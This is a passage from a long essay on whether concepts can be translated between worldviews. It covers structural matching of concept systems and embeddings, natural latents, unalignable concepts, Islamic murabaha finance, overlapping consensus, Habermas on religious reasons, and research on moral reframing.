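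Robinette and colleagues still conclude that the parties mean different things by "election integrity", because they use the same words alongside different ones. By 2024, Democrats used "voter" alongside advice on how to vote, and Republicans used it alongside "purge" and "requires proof citizenship". This shows that the parties tell their constituents different things. It is less clear that they mean different things by the term, since they could agree on what integrity requires and disagree about how many non-citizens vote.

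Political party may not be the best way to group people when comparing what words mean to them. Edelman reported in 2025 that people's associations with freedom, justice and authority were related to their personalities and moral outlooks. Comparable research on religious groups is harder to find, although some words in the Reddit study, such as "secular", concern religion.

### Concepts, beliefs or topics

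In the 2021 newsletters, the parties' uses of "stolen" were nearly as close as they ever got, even though the parties disagreed sharply about whether the 2020 election had been stolen. Democrats denied it, while some Republicans asserted it and others denied it. They were discussing the same claim in much the same words, and a model based only on neighbouring words can easily miss a "not". For "trust", some of the Democrats' uses came from discussions of blind trusts, a financial arrangement for politicians, which increased the distance between the parties' uses without revealing any disagreement about elections.

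How people use words also depends on their audience. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (2025) measured the correlation between moral and partisan language in Reddit comments. For right-wing users, it was 0.40 in right-wing forums and 0.12 in mixed ones. These users presumably had the same concepts of right and wrong in both.

Researchers can rule out differences of topic by asking everyone the same question, as Marti and colleagues did. They can also change one word or phrase in a question and see whether the answers change. *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?* (2025) describes an experiment in which American conservatives were about 11 points more likely than liberals to call their "mental health" excellent or very good. The gap disappeared when the question asked about "overall mood" instead. The two groups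 therefore seem to respond differently to the phrase "mental health", and a survey that used only that phrase would have exaggerated how differently they feel. But mood and mental health aren't the same thing, so liberals might be in equally good moods and still have worse mental health.

Separating concepts from beliefs is harder. Suppose researchers describe a county that removes 1,000 names from its voter list, 990 belonging to non-citizens and 10 to citizens entitled to vote. They ask Democrats and Republicans whether this protected the integrity of the election. Everyone has the same figures, so beliefs about how often non-citizens register can't explain a difference in the answers. If the two sides still disagree, they may have different concepts of integrity. Or they may share a concept that requires both keeping out ineligible voters and letting in eligible ones, but disagree about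 which mistake is worse.

More cases would help. If Republicans said that wrongly removing the ten citizens did no damage to integrity, we would naturally say they had a different concept of it. If they said the removal did some damage but was worth it, we would naturally say they had a different opinion. But Davidson would point out that we don't have to describe either pattern of answers that way. An election official who has to keep one list of voters for both parties can learn from the answers which removals each side will object to, without deciding how many concepts of integrity there are.

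## Finding a translation from the structure of concepts alone

Thompson and colleagues needed a dictionary before they could compare the neighbours of "beautiful" with those of *beau*. Fodor and Lepore thought every comparison of belief systems needs shared reference points of this kind, and a holist seems to have none. But perhaps the relations among concepts are enough. Structural matching pairs concepts by aligning the patterns of relations among them. If two communities connect their concepts in the same pattern, someone might use this method to work out which concept corresponds to which, without a dictionary and without pointing at anything.

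### Four words and 24 pairings

Suppose an English speaker rates how closely four things go together, from 0 to 10.

| | milk | cow | horse | cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | – | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| cow | 7 | – | 9 | 3 |
| horse | 1 | 9 | – | 5 |
| cart | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

A speaker of an unknown language does the same for four words of her own.

| | bol | dak | fim | gur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bol | – | 2 | 4 | 8 |
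| dak | 2 | – | 0 | 6 |
| fim | 4 | 0 | – | 3 |
| gur | 8 | 6 | 3 | – |

"Milk" could correspond to any of the four foreign words, "cow" to any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 24 possible matchings. To score a matching, we find the difference between the rating for each pair of English words and the rating for the corresponding foreign pair, then add up the six differences. Matching milk with dak, cow with gur, horse with bol and cart with fim compares 7 with 6, 1 with 2, 0 with 0, 9 with 8, 3 with 3 and 5 with 4, for a total of 4. The next best matching is the reverse, with milk as fim, cow as bol, horse as gur and cart as dak, and it scores 8. The other 22 score 14 or more. Someone who knew nothing else about the language could therefore guess that "gur" means "cow".

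The guess depends on the English ratings being lopsided. Suppose the English speaker had rated horse and cart at 7, the same as milk and cow, and cow and cart at 1, the same as milk and horse. The chain from milk to cart would then look the same from either end, and the two best pairings would tie at 8. No ratings from the other speaker could break this tie. If every English word went equally well with every other, all 24 pairings would tie.

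One fact from outside the tables is enough to break the first tie. If we see the other speaker milk a cow while saying "gur", we know what "gur" means, and we can then work out the other three words from the ratings.

### Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm

Two systems of ten concepts each can be matched one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways, and two systems of twenty in more than two quintillion, so nobody can match large systems by checking every possibility. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) proposed ABSURDIST ("Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation"), a neural network that avoids this exhaustive search.

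The network has one unit for each possible match, so four words on each side need 16 units. A unit's activity represents how good its match looks so far. The units adjust one another over many rounds. "Milk is dak" and "cow is gur" strengthen each other, because the English rating for milk and cow (7) is close to the foreign rating for dak and gur (6). "Milk is dak" and "milk is fim" weaken each other, because milk should have only one counterpart. Small early differences grow until, for each word, the unit for one match is much more active than the others.

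The algorithm was meant to answer the instability objection to holism. In *Connecting concepts to the world and each other*, Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky (2005) ask how two people can both have the concept of a dog when they know different things about dogs. On a structural account, their concepts correspond if they have the most similar places in their respective systems, even if the two people share no beliefs.

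This answers part of Fodor and Lepore's objection, because nobody has to match any concepts in advance. But both tables still have to record the same relation. If one speaker had rated how alike things look and the other how often they occur together, comparing a 7 with a 6 would mean little. So the holist still needs the two systems to share a relation, though not a concept or belief.

The best available structural match can still be poor. Given a jurist's commercial concepts and a banker's, the algorithm would probably pair riba with interest, because interest is the closest concept in the banker's system. The unequal trade in dates, which counts as riba but isn't interest, would only lower the score somewhat.

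Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations suggest that the relations between concepts within each system can be enough for translation, but that they work better with outside information. Indiana University's *Making Comparisons*, a page about this research, concludes that theories that ground concepts in the world and theories that define them by their relations to each other shouldn't be seen as competitors. The cow example supports this, since one observation settled the meaning of four words.

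### Larger systems

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, score a pairing by its "alignment correlation" (unrelated to AI alignment). They rank every pair of concepts by similarity in each system and measure how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical. In the example above, the correct pairing scores 1 and the reversed one 0.89. Because only the order counts, the score doesn't change if one speaker gives higher ratings than the other throughout.

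They tested the score on systems built from text, images and sounds. For each level of accuracy, they sampled up to 10,000 pairings and checked whether more accurate pairings scored better. With 10 concepts from text and images, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. A larger vocabulary allows more wrong pairings, but it also gives each concept more relations that can distinguish it from the others.

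Some wrong pairings still scored higher than the right one. These were common in small systems, because a chance difference between the systems could make two concepts appear swapped. Adding a third system reduced the problem.

Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the score by 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin. The method therefore finds the right group much more easily than the right concept within it, which matters for anyone hoping to match the concepts of different cultures.

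Every concept in this test also had a counterpart in the other system. Most of the image systems relied on labels that people had given to photographs, so people had already sorted the world into the concepts to be matched. Riba and interest haven't been sorted in this way. *Roads and Love* showed that correct pairings usually score well, but finding the correct pairing among all the others is harder.

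Computer scientists have had some success finding translations from structure alone. MIT News describes work by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, who matched words across languages by comparing the distances between words within each language. Their method needs no bilingual texts, but it needs plenty of text in each language.

### Translating between text models

Embeddings allow a much larger test. Some models embed whole passages instead of single words, and two models can represent the same passage with lists of numbers that have nothing obvious in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network, vec2vec, to convert one model's lists into the other's. They gave it a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, so no passage appeared in both forms.

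They trained the network to meet several conditions. Its converted lists had to pass as genuine when checked by a second network, which was learning to tell the two apart. A list converted into the other model's form and back had to come out almost unchanged. Passages that were close together before conversion had to be about equally close afterwards, much as in the example with the four words.

To test a conversion, the researchers searched 8,192 genuine lists for the one closest to the converted list. Across 20 combinations of five models, the closest list belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the combination. They also report similarities of up to 0.96 between converted lists and the correct ones, where 1 is the maximum, but high similarity alone is weak evidence that a conversion works. In one combination, an older matching method reached a similarity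 of 0.85 and found almost none of the right passages, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and found 95 per cent of them.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and encyclopedia text, and it worked less well on hospital records. For one pair of models, it found the right record only 1 per cent of the time, though it still matched records perfectly for two models whose lists were already similar. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

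The approach also works between people, at least for what they see. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. The researchers learned to translate one person's brain responses into another's from scans in which the two people saw different photographs, then tested the translation on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. The correct photograph ranked 2.7th on average, compared with 258th for guessing.

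These results are impressive for matching without a dictionary, but the systems had a lot in common. The five models have similar designs and learn from text, and the eight people have the same kind of eyes and looked at similar pictures.

### Text and images

Jha and colleagues took inspiration from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that models converge on one representation of the world as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. If that were true, the concepts of any two sufficiently capable minds in the same world might be easy to match.

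Huh and colleagues tested this by counting shared neighbours. For each captioned photograph, they used an image model to find the ten most similar photographs and a text model to find the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of the ten items that appear in both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. With 1,024 items, the average score was 0.135, so slightly more than one of the ten neighbours matched. With 15 million items, it was 0.008, so fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched.

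In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other cars. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the text model's may be captions that mention the same make. Both sets are sensible, but they no longer overlap. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement remained stable as the collection grew.

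Size alone doesn't explain the fall, because pairs of text models, and pairs of image models, still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours in the larger collections. Short captions don't fully explain it either. In a separate test, longer captions brought text and image models closer together, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, when they still agreed much less than two image models do. The image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

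Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, think the trouble comes from how people train the models. They prove that, in an idealised world, models of different kinds of data will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each learns to treat separate observations of one scene as similar. Two captions by different people would count as separate observations. A language model instead learns to continue a document, so it has to keep track of details of wording that can't be inferred from a photograph.

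Their own text model, trained on separate captions, scored 0.184 on the shared-neighbour test, compared with 0.154 for a language model about 660 times its size. This is good evidence that training matters as well as scale. But they used the 1,024-item version of the test, where ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of the collection, so the result doesn't show that fine structure also matches. They also matched text to images without paired examples, and the correct category, out of only 100, was among the top five guesses 64 per cent of the time.

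Researchers can do more with some paired examples, because the known pairs determine the rest of the translation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between a text-only model and one that also handles images. They then took the text model's difference between "elephant" and "dog", two words left out of the fitting, and used the rotation to apply it to the other model, which made that model call a dog in a photograph an elephant.

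Neither vec2vec nor the test by Koepke and colleagues concerned moral concepts. If moral concepts behave like the others, structural matching should put "chaste" among words for sexual conduct and "riba" among words for finance. It would be less reliable for deciding whether an engaged couple who share a flat are chaste, or whether trading two eggs for one is riba. People with different worldviews usually need help with these finer distinctions.

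### Natural latents

Structural matching searches for a translation that scores well, but the highest-scoring translation can be wrong. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be expressed in another's terms.

The thought experiment has two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, which the agent doesn't observe directly. For example, the observations might be the detailed states of two separate parts of a gas, and Alice's variable might be the gas's temperature. The variable has to explain the connection completely, so once an agent knows the variable's value, one observation provides no further information about the other. Bob may use any hidden variable that meets this condition, however strange.

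Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if she can work it out from either observation alone. "A function of" means that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can calculate hers. They call a variable a natural latent if it makes the observations independent and can be worked out from each of them alone. Temperature is close to a natural latent because it can be worked out from each part of the gas, and the parts have almost nothing else in common.

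The proof has two halves, and the exact version of each is short.

- Suppose Alice can read her variable off either observation. Fix any value of Bob's variable, and suppose hers could still take two values. Bob's variable makes the observations independent, so the first observation would sometimes indicate one value while the second indicated the other. But the two readings always agree, so this can't happen. Bob's variable therefore determines hers.
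- Now suppose Alice has the guarantee for any variable Bob might use. He might use the first observation itself, since once he knows it, the second can't tell him anything more about it. Her variable must then be a function of the first observation. He might equally use the second, so it must be a function of that too.

Suppose a court rules a contract permitted or forbidden with equal probability. Clerks in two towns copy the ruling into their ledgers and add a note on the local weather, which is unrelated between the towns. Alice's hidden variable is the ruling. She can read it off either ledger, and once she knows it, neither ledger helps her predict the other. Bob's variable might be the ruling together with the weather in the first town. He can always recover Alice's variable from his by ignoring the weather.

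The reverse isn't guaranteed. If Alice adds the first town's weather to her variable, the variable still makes the ledgers independent, but nobody can read all of it off the second ledger. If Bob tracks only the ruling, he can't recover her variable.

Next, suppose the second clerk writes down the wrong ruling 10 per cent of the time. The ruling still makes the ledgers independent, but someone with only the second ledger can no longer be sure what it was. Information theorists measure this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a 10 per cent error, it is

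−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

Bob could use the second clerk's entry as his hidden variable, which would leave him with exactly this much uncertainty about Alice's. No other permitted variable would leave him more uncertain. Once he knows such a variable's value, he can learn nothing more about the first ledger from the second, so he knows at least as much about the ruling as someone who has only the second ledger. The guarantee is now weak, because the ruling contained only one bit.

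More evidence makes the guarantee stronger. In an example of Wentworth and Lorell's, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. She can tell from either batch which side came up more often in the other, unless the coin is almost fair. Her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. Concepts that show up in many places, like the bias of this coin, are therefore more likely to be translatable than those that depend on a single sign.

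The theorem doesn't fully answer Quine, because it can't be used to choose between translating "gavagai" as "there is a rabbit" and as "there is an undetached rabbit-part". Any two natural latents for the same observations are functions of each other, so they carry the same information. The two translations also carry the same information, because each is true whenever the other is, so the theorem treats them as one variable.

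### Whether a moral concept could qualify

Chastity in the sociologist's parish shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The two observations could be what the priest and a neighbour say about a man, and the hidden variable could be whether he is chaste by the parish's standards. Either person's remarks would be a fairly good guide to whether he is. But if both have heard about the same affair, the priest's remarks help to predict the details of the neighbour's even when we already know that the man isn't chaste, so the observations aren't independent given the hidden variable. A variable that contained all the gossip would do better at making them independent, but it would not be the concept of chastity.

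The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but people with different worldviews often don't. A Zande who trusts the oracle about Ndoruma's medicine expects a witness to confirm the oracle's answer, and Evans-Pritchard doesn't. They may share many predictions about chickens and granaries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can translate concepts that matter mainly where their predictions differ.

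Where the conditions do hold, they support fluent use at most, not endorsement.

"Ought" is harder still. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling could agree on everything that will happen if someone pushes the man off the footbridge, and on every hidden variable that explains it, but disagree about whether to push him. If we use the concept to settle what to do, it needn't explain any observation. Boyd's account offers more hope. If "good" refers to whatever helps people flourish, that property might show up separately in a village's health, schools and friendships. Someone would still have to show empirically that it also accounts for the connections among them, which would be difficult.

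### Concepts with no faithful match

Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that some concepts have no faithful match in another language. Their main example is the Mandarin phrase *xinku le*, used roughly to mean "you've worked hard." Superiors say it to subordinates, colleagues say it to one another, and people use it in service encounters and sometimes ironically. The English "good job" doesn't distinguish these four uses in the same way.

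Their definition starts with a language model that gives a separate embedding to each occurrence of a phrase in context. The occurrences form a cloud of points, in which ironic uses may gather in one region and a boss's thanks in another. A translation maps the Mandarin cloud onto the English one, and it has to meet two conditions:

- It must bring the centre of the first cloud close to the centre of the second.
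- It must roughly preserve which uses are nearest to which.

Two concepts are unalignable if no map meets both conditions within chosen tolerances. The map must send each Mandarin use to an actual English use. Otherwise, one could slide the whole Mandarin cloud until its centre met the English one, without changing any distance within it.

Whether a pair counts as unalignable depends on the model and the tolerances as well as on the two languages. Hsieh and Lian accept that two models may disagree, and regard this as an advantage because they want to evaluate models. But this dependence means that the definition doesn't identify concepts that people can't understand across languages. A few sentences of English were enough to explain the four uses of xinku le, even though substitution fails.

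English speakers may make the same distinctions with several phrases. A researcher could describe the four situations to bilingual speakers and ask what they would say in each one in English. If they said "thanks for staying late" to a subordinate and "cheers" to a driver, English would have no single match for xinku le but would have words for its uses.

Hsieh and Lian illustrate the cloud for xinku le with synthetic points, not measured ones, and their evidence that unalignable concepts exist is indirect. Part of it comes from a preliminary test of a Google model's translations in 204 languages, with ten sentences per language and a single run. A language's family predicted translation quality about as well as the amount of data available for it did, while its script was not a significant predictor. They take this to suggest that the structure of languages matters as well as exposure to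 them. But they tested each factor separately, and languages in the same family often have similar amounts of data, so the apparent effect of family may partly be an effect of data. The test also didn't single out concepts like xinku le.

Their case study of Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, has a similar problem. Inside nine models, Yami resembled other languages in its Austronesian family, but also unrelated languages with little online text, such as Yoruba and Hausa. Across 16 languages, distance from Yami correlated at 0.88 with the amount of text available. Earlier researchers had found that word embeddings fail to match even between closely related languages, but some of them attributed much of this to too little text and differences in training. Hsieh and Lian acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out that more data would fix the failures.

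They suggest a cleaner test using a single Mandarin word, *qing*, which mainly meant "circumstance" or "true state of affairs" in classical texts and now means "feeling". Comparing its old and new uses would keep the language, the word and the model the same. But models are trained mostly on recent web text and far less on classical Chinese, so a poor match could still mean that the model learned the older uses badly.

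## Agreeing on rules without sharing concepts

People whose concepts don't match can still sign the same contract. The jurist and the banker classify most transactions differently, yet a bank that knows little about riba can sell a devout Muslim a house on terms that satisfy both the bank and the buyer, without either having to accept the other's reasons.

### One contract, two descriptions

The bank can do this through *murabaha*, a sale at a disclosed mark-up, as when El-Gamal's customer buys a car on credit. In *Interpretive Letter #867* (1999), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, considered whether a bank could use murabaha to finance houses and business stock, and described the procedure. The customer finds a house and agrees a price with the seller. The bank checks her credit as it would for a mortgage, buys the house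 and immediately resells it to her for the price plus its costs and a profit. She pays at least a quarter of the original price at once and the rest in instalments, secured by a mortgage on the house.

Suppose the house costs $200,000 and she pays $50,000 at once. A conventional bank that lent her the other $150,000 for ten years at 6 per cent would collect 120 payments of about $1,665. These total roughly $199,840, of which $49,840 is interest. A bank using murabaha can add a mark-up of $49,840 and collect the same payments. The bank in the OCC's letter planned to base its profit on LIBOR, then a standard interest rate on loans between banks.

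Jurists who approve of murabaha say that the bank has bought a house and sold it, and that a seller may charge more to someone who pays later. The OCC approved murabaha for nearly the opposite reason. American law lets national banks lend money but restricts their purchases of real estate, and the OCC found the "economic substance" of the transaction equivalent to a mortgage. The bank would own the house only "for a moment in time", never take possession of it, run no more risk than a lender does, and record the transaction as a loan.

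The two sides therefore accept the same contract but describe it in conflicting ways. If the jurist adopted the regulator's description, he would have to call the mark-up riba. If the regulator treated the purchase as real, it would have to ask whether the bank was allowed to buy houses.

### Whether murabaha disguises interest

Many critics, including El-Gamal, think the jurists' description is a fiction. In Islamic law a seller earns his profit partly by bearing the risks of ownership, but a bank that owns a house for a moment bears almost none. *Examining US approvals of Islamic financing products* (2016) looked at three products submitted to American authorities and found that each, judged by its economic substance, had a risk-free element.

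Defenders of murabaha can cite the Qur'an, which answers people who say that trade is just like riba by saying that God has permitted trade and forbidden riba. A sale therefore can't be riba merely because it resembles a loan. But this doesn't settle whether a bank that owns goods only for a moment has really bought them. Taqi Usmani permits murabaha if the bank really owns the goods and bears their risk, however briefly, but he still describes it as a device for escaping interest and not as an ideal.

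"Disguise" is slightly too strong, because the classification has some consequences. If the customer falls six months behind, a conventional lender can charge her interest on the arrears. A seller has already fixed the price, and charging her more for extra time would be riba by the Fiqh Academy's definition. But the critics are right that she pays what a borrower would as long as she pays on time. The arrangement works as long as enough Muslims think the form of the contract matters. If customers came to agree with the critics, they would have no reason to prefer it to a mortgage, though it would still satisfy the regulator.

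### Rights without a common justification

The best-known statement of this kind of agreement concerns the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. While governments were drafting it, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, asked thinkers from various countries what human rights are based on. In his introduction to the collected replies, published in 1949, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They said they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain derived rights from natural law, which he thought God had made, but he didn't expect a Marxist to accept that.

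Maritain's story is weak evidence of how the Declaration came about. In the *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Mark Goodale describes tracing a striking claim about UNESCO's committee of philosophers back through a popular history to this one volume. In an interview for the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*, the historian Samuel Moyn points out that Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Declaration. Still, what Maritain described is clearly possible. A Catholic can oppose torture because people bear God's image, a utilitarian can oppose it because it causes suffering, and both can vote for the article that forbids it.

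In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, written for a workshop in Bangkok, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) described a consensus in which civilisations with incompatible views of God and human nature accept the same norms of conduct, and each justifies them in its own way. *A World Consensus on Human Rights?*, the version published in Dissent, adds that they would be content to live with these differences. Taylor thought they might not even need the concept of a right, which treats protection from torture as something a person possesses and can claim. A community could instead forbid torture by imposing a duty on everyone. One of his examples was Thai Buddhist reformers who supported democracy and human rights because they were committed to non-violence. He thought people could agree in this way before they understood one another's reasons, though he hoped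 they would come to understand them later.

Taylor started from the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had proposed a theory of justice for a whole society but came to doubt that free citizens would ever all accept the philosophy behind it. As the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains, he argued that they could still reach an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same principles of justice on the basis of their different religions and philosophies.

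Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other where neither could win, and either side might have stopped once it grew stronger. In an overlapping consensus, each side has moral reasons of its own to keep the arrangement even if it gains power. This makes the agreement more stable, but it requires more common ground than Maritain's list does. Citizens must share a conception of justice in which they see one another as free and equal, and some traditional worldviews have no such idea.

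### Agreement on cases and on slogans

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that judges often agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without settling fundamental principles. Suppose three judges order a landlord to return a deposit because he never listed the damage in writing. One cares about efficient markets, another about tenants' rights and the third about keeping promises, but they don't need to discuss these concerns to decide the case. When judges can't agree on an abstraction, Sunstein says, they look for agreement on something more particular.

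People can also agree on an abstract principle and leave the particulars open. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and thinks such principles make it possible to write constitutions. In an earlier passage that the Legal Theory Lexicon reprints, he observes that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The idea is older than its name, and Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage by John Stuart Mill on how people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

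Murabaha is an agreement on a particular practice, while much of the Declaration consists of abstract formulas. Parties who agree on a practice know what to do now, but they have little guidance for the next product a bank invents. A formula seems to cover every future case, but the parties may find that they expected different things from it.

### Specimens and pidgins

Scientists cooperate in similar ways. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how changes in the environment drive evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and trappers wanted money. They could all work with the same dead animal, as long as whoever caught it recorded where, when and in what surroundings. Star and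 Griesemer called such things boundary objects, because they are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

The historian of physics Peter Galison found that theorists, experimenters and engineers could coordinate on a project even when they disagreed about what they were doing. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he compared them to peoples who trade goods that mean quite different things to each of them. Such peoples may develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trade, which can grow into a full language, or creole, if they keep dealing with each other long enough. Galison called the places where this happens in science trading zones.

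These two accounts answer Kuhn's worry about incommensurable theories without requiring translation. A trapper only has to fill in a form, not translate Grinnell's concept of an environment. But the form works only because both men know what a date and a river are, so even here the parties share many ordinary concepts, as Davidson would expect.

The arrangements differ in how much the parties need to share:

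| Arrangement | What the parties must share | What they may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary object | An object and rules for recording or handling it | What it is for |
| Murabaha | A contract and a schedule of payments | Whether it is a sale or in effect a loan |
| Trading zone | A working language for one project | What the work means in their wider theories |
| Incompletely theorised agreement on a case | A result and a narrow reason for it | The principle behind it |
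| Incompletely theorised agreement on a formula | A form of words and some clear cases | What it requires in other cases |
| Unforced consensus | Norms of conduct | Their justification, and perhaps whether to express them as rights |
| Overlapping consensus | A conception of justice among free and equal citizens | Religion and general philosophy |

### Habermas on religious reasons

A legislature can't always leave its reasons unstated, because it has to justify its laws to the people who must obey them. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that citizens may argue in religious terms in newspapers, meetings and campaigns, but that somebody must translate these arguments into language accessible to every citizen, whatever their faith, before parliaments, courts or ministries rely on them. He reasons that a state which uses force on everyone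 shouldn't do so on grounds that only some people could accept.

Habermas's favourite example of a successful translation comes from Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. A secular citizen can take from this the idea that all people have equal dignity. In a 2001 speech, Habermas applied the story to genetic engineering, arguing that if one person designed another's genes, the two could no longer regard each other as equally free.

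The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected to requirements of this kind because many believers think they ought to base their political decisions on their faith. Secular citizens can use their own reasons in parliament, while believers have to find other reasons or accept that their real ones won't count.

Habermas agreed that the state shouldn't ask believers to separate their religious convictions from their political ones. On his account, a believer who can't find a secular version of his religious reasons may state them anyway and leave others to translate them. Secular citizens must help, and they must be open to the possibility that religious arguments contain some truth. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected that this is too much to ask of secular citizens who sincerely believe they contain none. Habermas's proposal divides the work more fairly, but everyone still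 translates from religious into secular language. Asad's complaint about weaker languages applies here, since only the religious argument has to change before it can become law.

Translation may also lose content. Habermas himself said in the 2001 speech that something was lost when sin became guilt, because people who ask to be forgiven want more than to make up for the harm they did. Riba would lose even more. Suppose a Muslim legislator wants to ban interest and argues that lenders ought to share their borrowers' losses. A secular colleague can weigh this argument, and might support a ban on some harsh loans. But the argument gives her no reason to object to trading two measures of dates for one. And if economists showed that interest does borrowers no harm, she would withdraw her support and the legislator would not. The translation gives them something to vote on together, but she can't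 learn from it what he means by riba.

### Arguing from the audience's values

An advocate can also argue from her audience's worldview instead of her own. Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture and thought it acceptable if the speaker is open about not holding the beliefs she argues from. Psychologists study a similar practice called "moral reframing". They usually start from Haidt's five moral domains, on the view that American liberals care most about harm and fairness, and that conservatives care more than liberals do about loyalty, authority and purity.

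Few people reframe their arguments unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, with a chance of a bonus if they succeeded. Only 9 per cent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74 per cent appealed to liberal values and 34 per cent contradicted conservative ones. Of 84 conservatives asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8 per cent appealed to liberal values.

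Feinberg and Willer then wrote reframed arguments themselves and measured support for each policy on five-point scales:

| Policy | Audience | Reframed argument | Compared with | Gain in support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Uninsured people spread disease (purity) | Fairness argument | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Universal health care | Conservatives | The same | Fairness argument | 0.26 (−0.02 to 0.54) |
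| Military spending | Liberals | The army helps poor people get ahead (fairness) | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Gay couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Fairness argument | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | The same | Article on skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| Official English | Liberals | It protects immigrants from discrimination (fairness) | Article on neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

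Half a point on a five-point scale would matter in politics, but the intervals are wide and several come close to zero. The figures for "conservatives" are also estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, who would not be very conservative. In the health-care study, that person would score about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is moderate.

Later results are mixed, at least for the environment, which researchers have studied most. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, gave 705 Americans either a plain environmental message or one about loyalty, authority or purity. Among those who read the plain message, intention to conserve was 0.15 points lower, out of seven, for each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. The moral messages changed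 this slope by −0.06 to 0.03, and no change was statistically significant. These messages were shorter than Feinberg and Willer's articles, which ran to 260–350 words, so a stronger argument might have done better. Kim and colleagues also mention a successful replication in Turkey and an unpublished failed one.

Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* that patriotic messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on climate change. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the work in two studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* and found no narrowing.

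One reason for the failures may be that researchers guess people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering three experiments and 3,455 people, found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages matched to a person's own top value modestly raised concern about climate change and support for policies, but messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a field experiment with 1,034 voters, 52 canvassers for the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood instead listened to find out what each voter valued before making their case. The conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, with some evidence that views on policy changed too.

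Reframing thus seems to work when the speaker knows the listener's values, and less reliably when she knows only how the listener votes. Even when it works, it may make the next compromise harder, because people may be less willing to give ground on an issue they see in moral terms. In three experiments on surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* found that moral arguments persuaded people but also led them to see the issue in more moral terms. Non-moral arguments also persuaded people, but led them to see the issue in less moral terms.

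### When a new case arrives

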